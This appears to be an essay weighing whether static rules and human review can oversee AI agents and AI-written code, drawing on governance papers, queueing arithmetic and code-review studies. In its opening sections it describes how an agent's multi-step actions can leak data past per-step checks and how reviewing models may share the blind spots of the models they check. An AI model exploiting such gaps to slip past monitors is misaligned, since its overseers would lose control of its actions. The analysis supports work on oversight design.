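# Can fixed rules and human review keep pace with AI agents and AI-written software?

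## The claim, the opposing claim and the terms

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. The tools might search the web, query a database, send email or run commands on a computer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. A chatbot that gives one answer and stops does not have this loop. A coding agent is an agent that writes and changes software.

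Organisations have long controlled software by having people read changes before they take effect and by setting rules in advance about what a program may do. Agents now write code and take actions faster than anyone can read them. Some writers conclude that neither control works any more. Others think both still work at scale, provided machines do the checking.

### Agents at work and the people who check them

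*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to prepare a quarterly report. The agent reads customer records, opens a financial database, fetches competitors' data from the web, draws charts and emails the result. Its execution path is the sequence of steps it takes on that run, with the input and output of each. The model chooses each step based on what the earlier steps returned instead of following a sequence written beforehand, so the same request may produce a different path tomorrow. Kaptein and his co-authors say they have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

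Human review means that a person examines a proposed change or action and decides whether it may proceed. In software, the author usually submits a change for review as a pull request before anyone merges it into the shared code base. For an agent's actions, the equivalent is an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses one action before the agent takes it. In automated review, software (often another language model) examines the change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. Review capacity is the number of changes or actions that the available people can examine properly in a given time.

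A static rule is a rule whose content people set before the system runs, such as "No financial data may leave the company by email." A compliance officer can apply this rule by reading outgoing mail. A program can also apply it by checking each email while the agent is running and blocking any that break the rule. This is called runtime enforcement.

### The argument that oversight cannot keep pace

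Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, makes the most general version of the argument. He says that in most governance, somebody defines the rules in advance, engineers build the system to comply, and accountability comes after the outcome. This worked because overseers could keep up, as when regulators inspected a factory's goods or auditors went through a bank's books. But agents make thousands of decisions, each in milliseconds, in sequences that no committee could reconstruct afterwards, let alone review as they happen. Rohde also argues that a chief executive who sets the strategy is in charge only in name if a system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews.

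This combines three difficulties that have different remedies. One is that there is too much output to read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if every agent action gets the same depth of human review, the burden grows in step with the number of actions. The limit applies to approving actions as much as to reading code. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that passes five actions a day to its human reviewer with one that passes five hundred, and treats the reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each request reduces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that the load per reviewer doubled at one software company that set out to double its output of pull requests.

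Speed is a separate problem from volume, because a single action can be too fast to stop even if it is the only one that day. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that a process in which a person has to notice, evaluate, escalate and act cannot intervene in 27 seconds. That figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike and refers to "lateral movement", an intruder's spread from one machine to the next, so it is a poor guide to how quickly an office agent does damage, but the general point doesn't depend on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents either, since some actions are irreversible. However, speed is only a problem when the reviewer watches the agent act. If the agent needs permission first, as when the quarterly report waits in an outbox until somebody approves it, its speed no longer matters for safety.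 Somebody then has to read everything in the outbox, which brings back the problem of volume.

The remaining difficulty would persist even with unlimited reviewers and time, because some violations show only across several steps. Reading a financial database and sending an email are both part of the agent's job, but reading the database and then emailing someone outside the company may be a leak. Kaptein and his co-authors note that inspecting either step alone would not reveal it. They also describe a bank with an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent, and the answer that comes back may carry information related to the deal, even though neither agent broke a rule on its own.

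Rohde describes a slower version of this, which he calls drift, where a thousand decisions, each defensible, add up to an outcome nobody wanted. I think drift is the harder case, because somebody could have named the dangerous combination that leaked the database in advance, but it isn't clear what anyone would have written down to prevent drift.

Rohde's paper is conceptual and contains no data. Its one practical case is a 2025 cyber operation in which people chose the targets and approved escalation while agents made the decisions in between. Rohde presents it as an illustration rather than a documented incident. The people in that case were the attackers, so it shows how little of an operation people may direct, but it shows little about how a well-meaning overseer fails.

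The theory needs a correction too. Rohde cites W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, as requiring a regulator to match the complexity and speed of the system it regulates. Ashby's law is about variety only: a regulator needs enough distinct responses to meet the distinct disturbances it faces. A fixed table of responses can meet that condition if the table is large enough. The law therefore counts against crude rules, and leaves open whether people can write good ones in advance. (Rohde's other source, Norbert Wiener, does support the point about speed, since delay degrades feedback control.)

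Rohde's conclusion is also milder than his rhetoric. He calls static rulemaking "necessary but insufficient" and proposes adding a "Governance Twin", a separate layer that monitors an agent's behaviour as it runs, detects drift and lets people step in.

### The reply that machines can do the checking

The opposing view mostly accepts that people cannot read everything. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) says that human review does not scale and concludes that an independent agent should review the code that agents write. People would step in only when that reviewer flags uncertainty or a change exceeds an explicit risk threshold. Developers would become "specifiers", who state requirements precisely enough for agents to act on them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, goes further by replacing the reviewer's judgement with mathematical proof. A person writes a formal specification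 of what the code must do, an AI system writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. The model can produce nonsense without doing harm, because nonsense fails the check and the model has to try again. Rahul Chandel makes the same argument about actions in BLOG@CACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, proposing that people define the rules and machines execute them. If this is right, people are needed only to choose the rules.

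That choice may be most of the difficulty. Kleppmann concedes that the challenge would move to writing the specification and knowing whether the proven properties are the ones people care about. Monperrus admits that a reviewing model may share the blind spots of a writing model from the same family. He suggests running several independent agents and requiring them to agree. A reader of Chandel's post objected that his proposal puts the governor inside the system it governs, with no separation of powers. Chandel replied that he meant routine compliance decisions, and that anything high-stakes should halt and go to a person.

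This side also has little evidence. Monperrus reports no new experiment, and Kleppmann offers a forecast. Kleppmann cites the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose 8,700 lines took 20 person-years to prove correct. For his forecast to hold, such proofs would have to take far less labor.

### What "static" means

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "static", which critics use for at least three faults.

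Sometimes they mean that a rule's text stays the same while the world changes. Rohde, for example, complains that a rule from 2024 cannot account for what an agent will decide in 2026.

Sometimes they mean that the decision comes before the agent runs, as when a company inspects an agent, approves it and then lets it run. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) identifies the gap this leaves: analysis of the code can limit what the code may do, but the model composes the details of each call, such as the address and contents of an email, only when it makes the call.

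And sometimes they mean that a check ignores what happened earlier in the run. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) gives the example of authorisation engines, programs that grant or refuse requests. An engine that judges each request without a record of earlier ones cannot apply a rule about a combination of requests.

Here is how three possible controls on the quarterly report compare:

| Control | Fixed text? | Decided before the run? | Ignores earlier steps? |
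|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's email tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check each email's address against an approved list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Block outside email once the agent has read the financial database | Yes | No | No |

Removing the email tool prevents the leak but also prevents the agent from sending any report. The approved list allows the leak if the client's address is on it. Blocking outside email after a database read prevents the leak and still allows other emails. The wording of this rule is as fixed as that of the other two. The policies that Kaptein and colleagues propose can work this way. Each is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same inputs, and the path so far is one of the inputs.

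So an objection to governance that is "static" in one sense may not apply to governance that is "static" in another. Mavračić, in *Governing AI that actually listens*, argues that checklists and approval workflows fail at the speed of agents, and recommends a set of executable rules that travels with the agent and applies at the moment of decision. This is an objection to deciding before the run. It doesn't apply to rules with fixed text, which the recommendation depends on. But in all of these arrangements, fixed text cannot cover a combination that nobody thought to name.

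### The arithmetic of a review queue

The volume problem can be put in numbers. Suppose that changes arrive at random, that a team reviews them one at a time, and that reading times vary at random around an average. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the average time from submission to decision is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in changes per week. If reviewers can handle 110 changes a week and 100 arrive, the average is 1/10 of a week, or half a working day. Only about 22 minutes of that is reading (a 40-hour week divided by 110), and the rest is waiting. If arrivals rise to 108, the average becomes half a week, which is two and a half working days. Eight per cent more changes have made the process five times slower. The reason is that spare time doesn't keep: the hour that reviewers had free on a quiet Monday is no use on a crowded Thursday, and near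 full capacity there are few free hours to absorb the crowd.

At 135 arrivals the formula no longer applies, because there is no stable average. The backlog grows by 25 changes a week. After ten weeks, 250 changes are waiting, which would take the whole team more than two weeks to clear even if nothing new came in.

The model leaves out some things that would lengthen the reviewers' queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyse a fuller version in which some errors escape review and return to the same team as correction work. If eight of every 100 changes return once, as jobs of ordinary size, the team has 108 jobs to handle instead of 100, and the half-day delay grows to two and a half days with no increase in new code. In their model, waiting time also grows with the variability of the work, so a few very long repairs can lengthen the queue even when the typical task gets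 quicker. These results are derived mathematically, so they don't establish how large the effect is in a real team.

An organisation can relieve an overloaded review queue in only four ways: accept fewer changes, add reviewers, spend less time reading each change, or use checks that need no reader. With 135 arrivals, returning to a half-day average would take a capacity of 145, which means about 32 per cent more reviewers or about 24 per cent less reading per change. To hire reviewers or turn away changes, somebody has to make a decision and accept the drawbacks, whereas reviewers can start reading less without one. Bartolucci and Vivo find that reading less is the rational response to congestion in their model, where reviewers let more low-risk and middling drafts through unchecked and spend less time on the ones they do check. I expect that a team that makes no decision will also end up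 reading less.

Automated checks reduce human review only to the extent that they don't refer work back to people. Suppose an automated reviewer refers one change in five to a person. At 135 changes a week, people have to read 27, which is easy. If agents then raise output tenfold, people have to read 270, and the team is overloaded again. The numbers are larger for agents' actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calculates that a check which wrongly flags one harmless action in a hundred produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

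## What human code review caught before AI wrote the code

How much a team loses by reading its changes less carefully depends on what human review achieved when people wrote the code. Most researchers measured this by counting the defects that reviewers found. Some checked whether reviewed code had fewer defects after release, which comes closer to measuring defects prevented. Others asked developers what they learned from reading each other's changes. The studies in this section date from 1976 to 2020, before coding agents came into use, so people wrote and reviewed all the code.

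### Fagan's inspections at IBM

Formal code review began at IBM, where Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, set out a procedure for a team of about four. The team inspected a program once when its detailed design was complete and again when the code first compiled cleanly. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, ran the inspection, and the others were the designer, the coder and a tester. It had five steps:

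1. **Overview.** The team learns how the program is meant to work. Fagan thought a code inspection could skip this.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the documents alone, along with a ranking of the error types that recent inspections had turned up.
3. **Inspection.** One member, usually the coder, talks the others through the program and covers every piece of logic and every branch at least once. They ask questions until somebody recognises an error. The moderator records its type and severity, and the team moves on without looking for a fix.
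4. **Rework.** The designer or coder fixes everything on the moderator's list.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks the fixes. If more than five per cent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Code inspection was slow. For systems programming, Fagan suggested that reviewers prepare at 125 lines of code an hour and inspect at 150, in sessions of no more than two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. At those rates, a team of four would need about 59 person-hours per thousand lines, not counting time to fix the errors.

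Fagan measured an inspection's yield as the percentage of the product's existing errors that it found. His best figure comes from a COBOL program that two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote in 1975. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand lines and later testing found another 8, so the inspections had caught 82 per cent. The program then ran for six months with no further errors found. In a systems-programming case, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Later testing also found 38 per cent fewer errors per thousand lines in a sample of inspected code than in code that had gone through a "walk-through", a looser meeting led by the code's author.

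These are high yields, but they come from the method's inventor, and the Aetna program had only 4,439 lines. The systems-programming figure leaves out any errors that customers found after delivery, and counting those would lower it. Both figures combine the design and code inspections, so reading the code alone caught less. Fagan warned that IBM's results could not represent every situation.

It also wasn't clear which part of the procedure found the most defects. Fagan thought that preparation turned up far fewer errors than the meeting. IfSQ's *Code Inspection Boosts Productivity*, a digest of older research, cites a study of 13 reviews at AT&T that found the opposite, with 90 per cent of the defects found in preparation and only about 10 per cent in the meeting. In the 1990s, *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* randomly assigned each of 88 inspections either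 one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn from 11 experienced developers. The researchers measured elapsed time, effort and the rate of defect detection, and concluded that the results challenged long-held beliefs about which arrangements were worth the time and effort.

### Review without the meeting

If people find most defects while reading alone, a team can drop the meeting, and most of the industry eventually did. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) describes the lighter practice that took over as informal, regular and based on a software tool. The programmer submits the changed files with a short description and picks reviewers, who read the change when it suits them, attach comments to particular lines and sign off. Reviewers don't have to cover every branch or use a checklist.

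An early large study of this kind of review, summarized in CM Crossroads, ended at Cisco in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, completing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines of code. They found far fewer defects per line when a change exceeded 200 lines, and the summary gives 400 lines as the absolute maximum. They also found fewer when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. According to the summary, a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

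The study measures defects found, and it has several weaknesses. Its writers worked with Smart Bear, which sold the review tool. According to a reader's notes at mikeconley.ca, a "defect" meant any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, so a renamed variable could count. The researchers didn't fully trust the tool's defect records, so they worked from the discussions in 300 of the reviews. The biggest problem is that nobody knew how many defects each change contained. Large changes may have had fewer defects per line to begin with, for example because much of the code had only moved from one file to another. The advice to stop after an hour comes partly from dividing 400 lines by a rate of 400 lines an hour, although according to the summary, other studies support it.

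The totals also suggest that Cisco's developers exceeded these limits. If 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, the average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, though a few enormous changes could account for much of that. Reading everything at 400 lines an hour, with one reviewer per change, would have taken each developer about four hours a week. With four people per change at Fagan's pace, it would have taken more than twice the developers' entire working time. Twenty years ago, developers already had to choose between reviewing code in depth and covering more of it, and those who used lighter review gave up depth for coverage.

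### What reviewers comment on

Bacchelli and Bird studied the lighter form of code review used at Microsoft, where more than 40,000 developers had used the company's review tool, CodeFlow. They watched and interviewed 17 people from 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing code, ranked first by 44 per cent of the programmers. Another 39 per cent ranked improving the code first, which meant making it more readable or consistent without correcting an error. The other reasons were finding a better solution, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and making sure more than one person understood each part of the code.

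The comments didn't match those priorities. Code improvements made up the largest group, at 29 per cent of comments, and only 14 per cent concerned defects. Most of the 78 defect comments pointed out small slips in logic, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement. Six were about high-level problems and five about security. One senior developer described reviews in which somebody commented on formatting but missed a security issue.

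Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to the difficulty of understanding someone else's change. Reviewers often didn't know why the author had made it, and survey respondents said finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Some reviewers admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in unfamiliar code.

The evidence on knowledge sharing comes mostly from people's own accounts. All but one of the 17 interviewees gave learning as a reason to review, but only 12 of the 570 comments pointed an author to something to learn from. A reviewer can learn a great deal from reading a change without writing anything, so the low count doesn't contradict the interviewees. But the study didn't test what anyone knew before and after a review.

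*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar proportions from Microsoft. About 15 per cent of comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half concerned the code's long-term maintainability. The paper is a two-page outline of a talk and gives neither a sample size nor a method. Its title is also stronger than its actual claim, which is that reviews "often" fail to find defects that should block a change.

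The title doesn't follow from the 15 per cent either. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that the share of comments that concern defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. Reviewers might find every bug and also write many comments about naming. The post suggests that with four comments per review, more than half of all reviews would include one about a defect. The figure is slightly lower, about 48 per cent (1 − 0.85⁴), if each comment independently has a 15 per cent chance of concerning a defect. But if nearly half of all reviews raise a possible defect, reviewers are still finding bugs.

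Code reviews can find many functional defects even when these are a small share of all the defects found. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) examined nine industrial and 23 student reviews, which had found 759 defects in total. Three quarters of these made the software harder to understand or change but didn't affect its visible behavior. The remaining quarter was roughly 190 functional defects, or about six per review. Like Fagan's and Cisco's figures, these don't show how many defects the reviewers missed.

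### Whether reviewed code had fewer defects later

Another approach is to see which parts of the code turn out to be faulty after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, did this for four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, two toolkits for graphics and image analysis. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then used regression to estimate how that count varied with review, controlling for factors such as the component's size, its earlier defects and how many people had worked on it.

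They first looked at coverage, the share of changes that had gone through review. Higher coverage went with fewer defects in all four models, but it added significant explanatory power in only two. The counts in the paper also allow a simpler comparison, without any controls, between components where every change had a review and the rest:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
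|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 18% (222 of 1,201) | 23% (32 of 138) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 11% (131 of 1,175) | 35% (56 of 162) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 13% (1 of 8) | 9% (14 of 162) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 16% (20 of 125) | 4% (4 of 93) |

Only Qt 5.1.0 shows a large difference in favour of review, and it is also the only release where McIntosh and his colleagues found significantly fewer defects in fully reviewed components. In ITK the difference is in the opposite direction. Components under heavy development may get more review and also have more defects, so this doesn't mean that review caused defects.

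A review can also be a formality, so the researchers looked at participation among the fully reviewed components, leaving out VTK because it had too few. Components with a larger share of changes approved without comment from another team member had more defects in all three remaining releases. Approval by the author alone was significantly linked with defects only in Qt 5.0.0, and reading faster than 200 lines an hour only in Qt 5.1.0. The researchers estimated that a typical Qt 5.0.0 component would have five additional defects if authors alone had approved at least 84 per cent of its changes, but they rounded every prediction up to a whole number, so the model's figure could be barely above four. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, a follow-up by McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015), added reviewers' expertise to the factors linked with quality.

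Other researchers could not reproduce the participation result. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reran the analysis on the original data and on data from Google's Chrome browser. Adding the review measures barely changed the models' R², the share of the variation in defects that a model accounts for. The strongest predictors were a component's earlier defects, its size and its number of authors.

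This weakens the case McIntosh and his colleagues made that review prevents defects, but it doesn't show that review prevents none. Reviewers had seen more than 98 per cent of the changes in Qt 5.0.0, so there was little unreviewed code to compare with. The controls may also hide part of the effect. If careless review let through a component's earlier defects, a model that uses those defects to predict later ones will understate the effect of review. Settling the question would require assigning changes at random to review or no review and following them after release, which none of these researchers did.

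### Was review ever a strong filter?

Monperrus argues that human reviewers were never reliable at catching deep logical bugs, as part of his case that human review is now redundant. The Microsoft comments give this some support, since only 11 of the 570 concerned high-level problems or security, and so do developers' own accounts of shallow reviews. But Monperrus cites Czerwonka and colleagues for the claim, and their outline has no figure for how many deep bugs reviewers missed. He also cites this 2015 outline when he says that people rubber-stamp code written by agents, which nobody could have observed at the time.

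In the older evidence, Fagan's teams caught most of the errors ever found in the programs he reports on, which doesn't fit the broader claim that review was poor at catching defects of every kind. But hardly anyone could apply their procedure to every change, so his catch rates are a poor guide to what companies lost when they began doing lighter reviews less carefully. The studies of comments and of later defects don't provide a catch rate for lighter review.

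Counting comments also misses any defect that an author fixes because a colleague is about to look. In about 15 per cent of the Cisco reviews, authors had annotated their changes before review, and reviewers found barely any defects in those changes. The researchers concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while preparing the explanation. The notes could instead have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out, but the researchers read 300 of these reviews and saw many cases where reviewers disputed the notes or thought about other parts of the code. This conclusion rests on the vendor's own reading of the discussions, but if it is right, some of the benefit of review came before the reviewer opened the file.

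The other conclusion is that review works when changes are small and reviewers know the code. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) lists both among good practices and calls the research on those practices "unambiguous". The evidence points fairly consistently in this direction. Cisco's reviewers found more defects per line in small changes. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors rated 33 per cent of a reviewer's comments as useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67 per cent by the reviewer's third review of it. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82 per cent of programmers said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper.

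"Unambiguous" is still too strong. The studies don't settle how large a change can be before review gets worse. Cisco's figures drop above 200 lines, whereas Czerwonka and colleagues noticed a decline only in reviews of 20 or more files. A comment can also be useful to an author without concerning a defect. Researchers did not assign small changes or knowledgeable reviewers at random in any of these studies, so a team that keeps changes small and uses knowledgeable reviewers may simply be more careful in general.

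Many teams didn't meet these conditions even before AI increased the volume of code. Reviewers struggle most with understanding why the author made a change, but in a 2016 survey of 911 Microsoft developers cited by Houck, only 26 per cent said they always described their changes in detail. Knowledge of the code is harder to supply than a description, because reviewers get much of it by reviewing. Czerwonka and colleagues report that a newcomer's comments became as useful as the project's long-term average by the fourth review of the same code. If a team stops reviewing part of its code, fewer people will be able to review that part well when something important changes.

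## What happened to review in firms that adopted AI coding tools

Three studies from 2026 examine how firms reviewed code after AI tools raised their output. At a company that had set out to double its pull requests, people read a smaller share of them than before. Across several hundred firms that adopted coding agents, review took longer and occupied more staff. In the third study, developers at a large software company described how reviewing had changed for them and what had helped.

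### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company with several hundred engineers emailed the engineering staff that AI should double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of two commercial coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of its developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data anonymously and took no part in the analysis.

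Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters had already been opening far more pull requests than their colleagues. The researchers instead compared each developer with the same person's past, and used the tools' logs to date the first use. Their simplest model was

log(pull requests in a month) = developer's usual level + β₁ × (using AI) + β₂ × (after the email) + error

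Each term in brackets equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β₁ is 0.354, which means about 42 per cent more pull requests, because the left side is a logarithm. A stricter version replaces the single term for the email with a separate term for every calendar month. It compares somebody who has just started using AI with colleagues in the same month whose use hasn't changed, which removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or a new model.

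Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It works if the adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' had they not adopted AI. The two trends did match in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption. But if a developer began working harder in the same month they began using AI, the estimated effect of AI would still include the results of that extra effort.

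Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the stricter model, AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. About 12 per cent comes as a jump when a developer starts using it, and the rest builds up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was significant at the five per cent level. Reviewers had to deal with every pull request, whatever caused the increase.

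The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. That is still far below the 200 lines at which Cisco's reviewers began to find fewer defects, so the trouble was the number of changes, not the size of the typical one.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests was growing fast, the table converts these percentages to counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025, on the assumption that the percentages start from the same months as the volume figure.

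| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, roughly what one would expect from 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

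A reviewer can read a good change closely and have nothing to add, so approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness. Reviewers already approved about half of all pull requests silently before the mandate. McIntosh and his colleagues linked silent approvals to later defects in open-source projects, but other researchers couldn't reproduce the result.

Human review could become thinner without anyone deciding that it should, but the company had to choose to automate review. It added AI reviewers, and late in the period it began to approve some pull requests automatically, as Meta has done with low-risk changes. The protection this gave depends on how many defects AI reviewers catch.

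Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more lightly than other code. The researchers compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, a person was just as likely to review the AI-authored pull requests as the others. The AI-authored ones received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge. The company doesn't attach the label at random, so these differences may partly reflect the kind of task that people give to AI. But the results suggest that review became lighter for all code, whether or not AI wrote it.

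### What a flat revert rate leaves out

Reverts did not increase when human review dropped. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. But reverts are a narrow measure of what goes wrong, so these results don't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

A team can repair a defect with a further change instead of undoing the original. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been using AI to clear old bugs, or AI may have been introducing new ones. The researchers had no issue-tracker records to distinguish the two. They also sorted pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, which could make fixes easier to recognise.

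They checked whether AI-authored changes tended to need quick repairs. The author of such a change was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same code repository within one or two weeks of the merge. This is reassuring about sudden breakage, but the test is crude because it misses fixes by colleagues and doesn't show whether a fix touches the AI-written code.

A revert also comes later than the change it undoes, so when output is growing, the share of pull requests that are reverts understates the share of changes that need reverting. Suppose that 2 per cent of changes always need reverting. If people notice within a month and volume grows 9 per cent a month, reverts will make up about 1.8 per cent of pull requests. If people take a year to notice, and volume has tripled by then, reverts will make up less than 0.7 per cent. The measure is therefore fairly good at detecting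 faults that appear at once but poor at detecting those that take longer to appear. The steepest rise in AI-authored code at this company came after November 2025, only months before the data end, so the data may miss many of the slower faults in that code.

Mäntylä and Lassenius found that most of the problems reviewers catch make code harder to maintain but don't break it, so they would never lead to a revert. If reviewers stop catching these problems, whoever has to modify the code next year will have more work to do.

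After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This means people seldom used AI to undo a change, perhaps because undoing one takes so little work. The figure doesn't show that people undid AI-written changes less often. The researchers conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and they say they can't rule out downsides that their measures miss.

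### Several hundred firms where review slowed down

Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied a much wider range of companies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells software that engineering organisations use to monitor their own work. The 14 November version, as summarised by Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and 445 million recorded events between January 2021 and August 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in the issue tracker Jira. Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after adoption, using the differences in when firms adopted. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

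The researchers separated AI assistants, which complete code that a person is mostly writing, from agents, which write and submit code from an instruction. Their estimates for agents grew between versions of the paper. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describe an earlier version with data up to March 2026.

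| After a firm adopted agents | Earlier version | Version of 14 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished work in Jira | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% (submission to merge) | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In both versions, code output grew faster than finished work, and review took about 50% longer. TechRadar reports that review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The estimate for finished work is less certain, because adding a few months of data and revising the sample changed the result from no detectable gain to a borderline one.

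In the November version, a change waited 59.9 per cent longer for a reviewer to pick it up, and active review then took 58.5 per cent longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms also reduced labour spent on coding by 22.7 per cent and increased labour spent on review by 43.4 per cent. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

Woodruff, a software writer, had claimed two days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp the large volume of AI code they receive. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper and now thinks the typical firm reviews code more closely. He argues that the review queue is a sign that review is working, because more code arrives, its quality is worse, and reviewers send the bad parts back.

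The evidence for harder reading is mixed. If review labour rose by 43.4 per cent and pull requests by 35.7 per cent, reviewers spent only about 6 per cent more labour on each one. Most of the extra time must then have been waiting, including pauses during a review while the author or reviewer did something else. The rise in comments may not reflect human effort either. According to Infobae, AI agents wrote 23 per cent of review comments in the earlier version. If the 35 per cent increase includes those, then for every 100 comments before adoption there were 135 afterwards, of which people wrote about 104. This calculation is rough because the two percentages may not describe the same set of pull requests, but it suggests that people may have written few extra comments.

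Infobae also reports, from the earlier version, that the share of pull requests human reviewers returned for corrections almost doubled. This result supports Woodruff better, because a reviewer who asks for a correction has at least found something to object to.

Rework also helps to explain why finished work grew so much less than code. Longer waits can't explain the gap alone, because a change that takes ten days to merge instead of seven still gets merged. If the wait is longer but stable, it delays output without reducing it. Finished work will lag month after month only if the backlog keeps growing, reviewers reject or return more changes, or each finished task involves more pull requests than before. The last of these can happen for reasons unrelated to review, such as an agent splitting one feature into four pull requests.

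Adding reviewers is harder than it looks from the labour figures. In Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8 per cent of reviews. Firms could move working hours from coding to review, but they couldn't quickly add people who knew a given part of the system.

### Output in 2031 and the weak link

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years under two scenarios that differ only in the assumed speed of review. Coding keeps getting faster in both. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8 per cent by 2031 and levels off, because from that point additional code can't get through review any sooner. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4 per cent. Output grows by an average of about 10 per cent a year in the first scenario and about 35 per cent a year in the second.

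The simulation extends estimates from the first years of coding agents to 2031, so its exact percentages deserve little confidence. The direction is more believable, because when work has to pass through two stages, improving only one of them helps less and less.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern in public software projects. Successive AI tools together increased coding activity by 180 per cent, but increased the number of projects by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

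They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Economists often write this kind of relationship as

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

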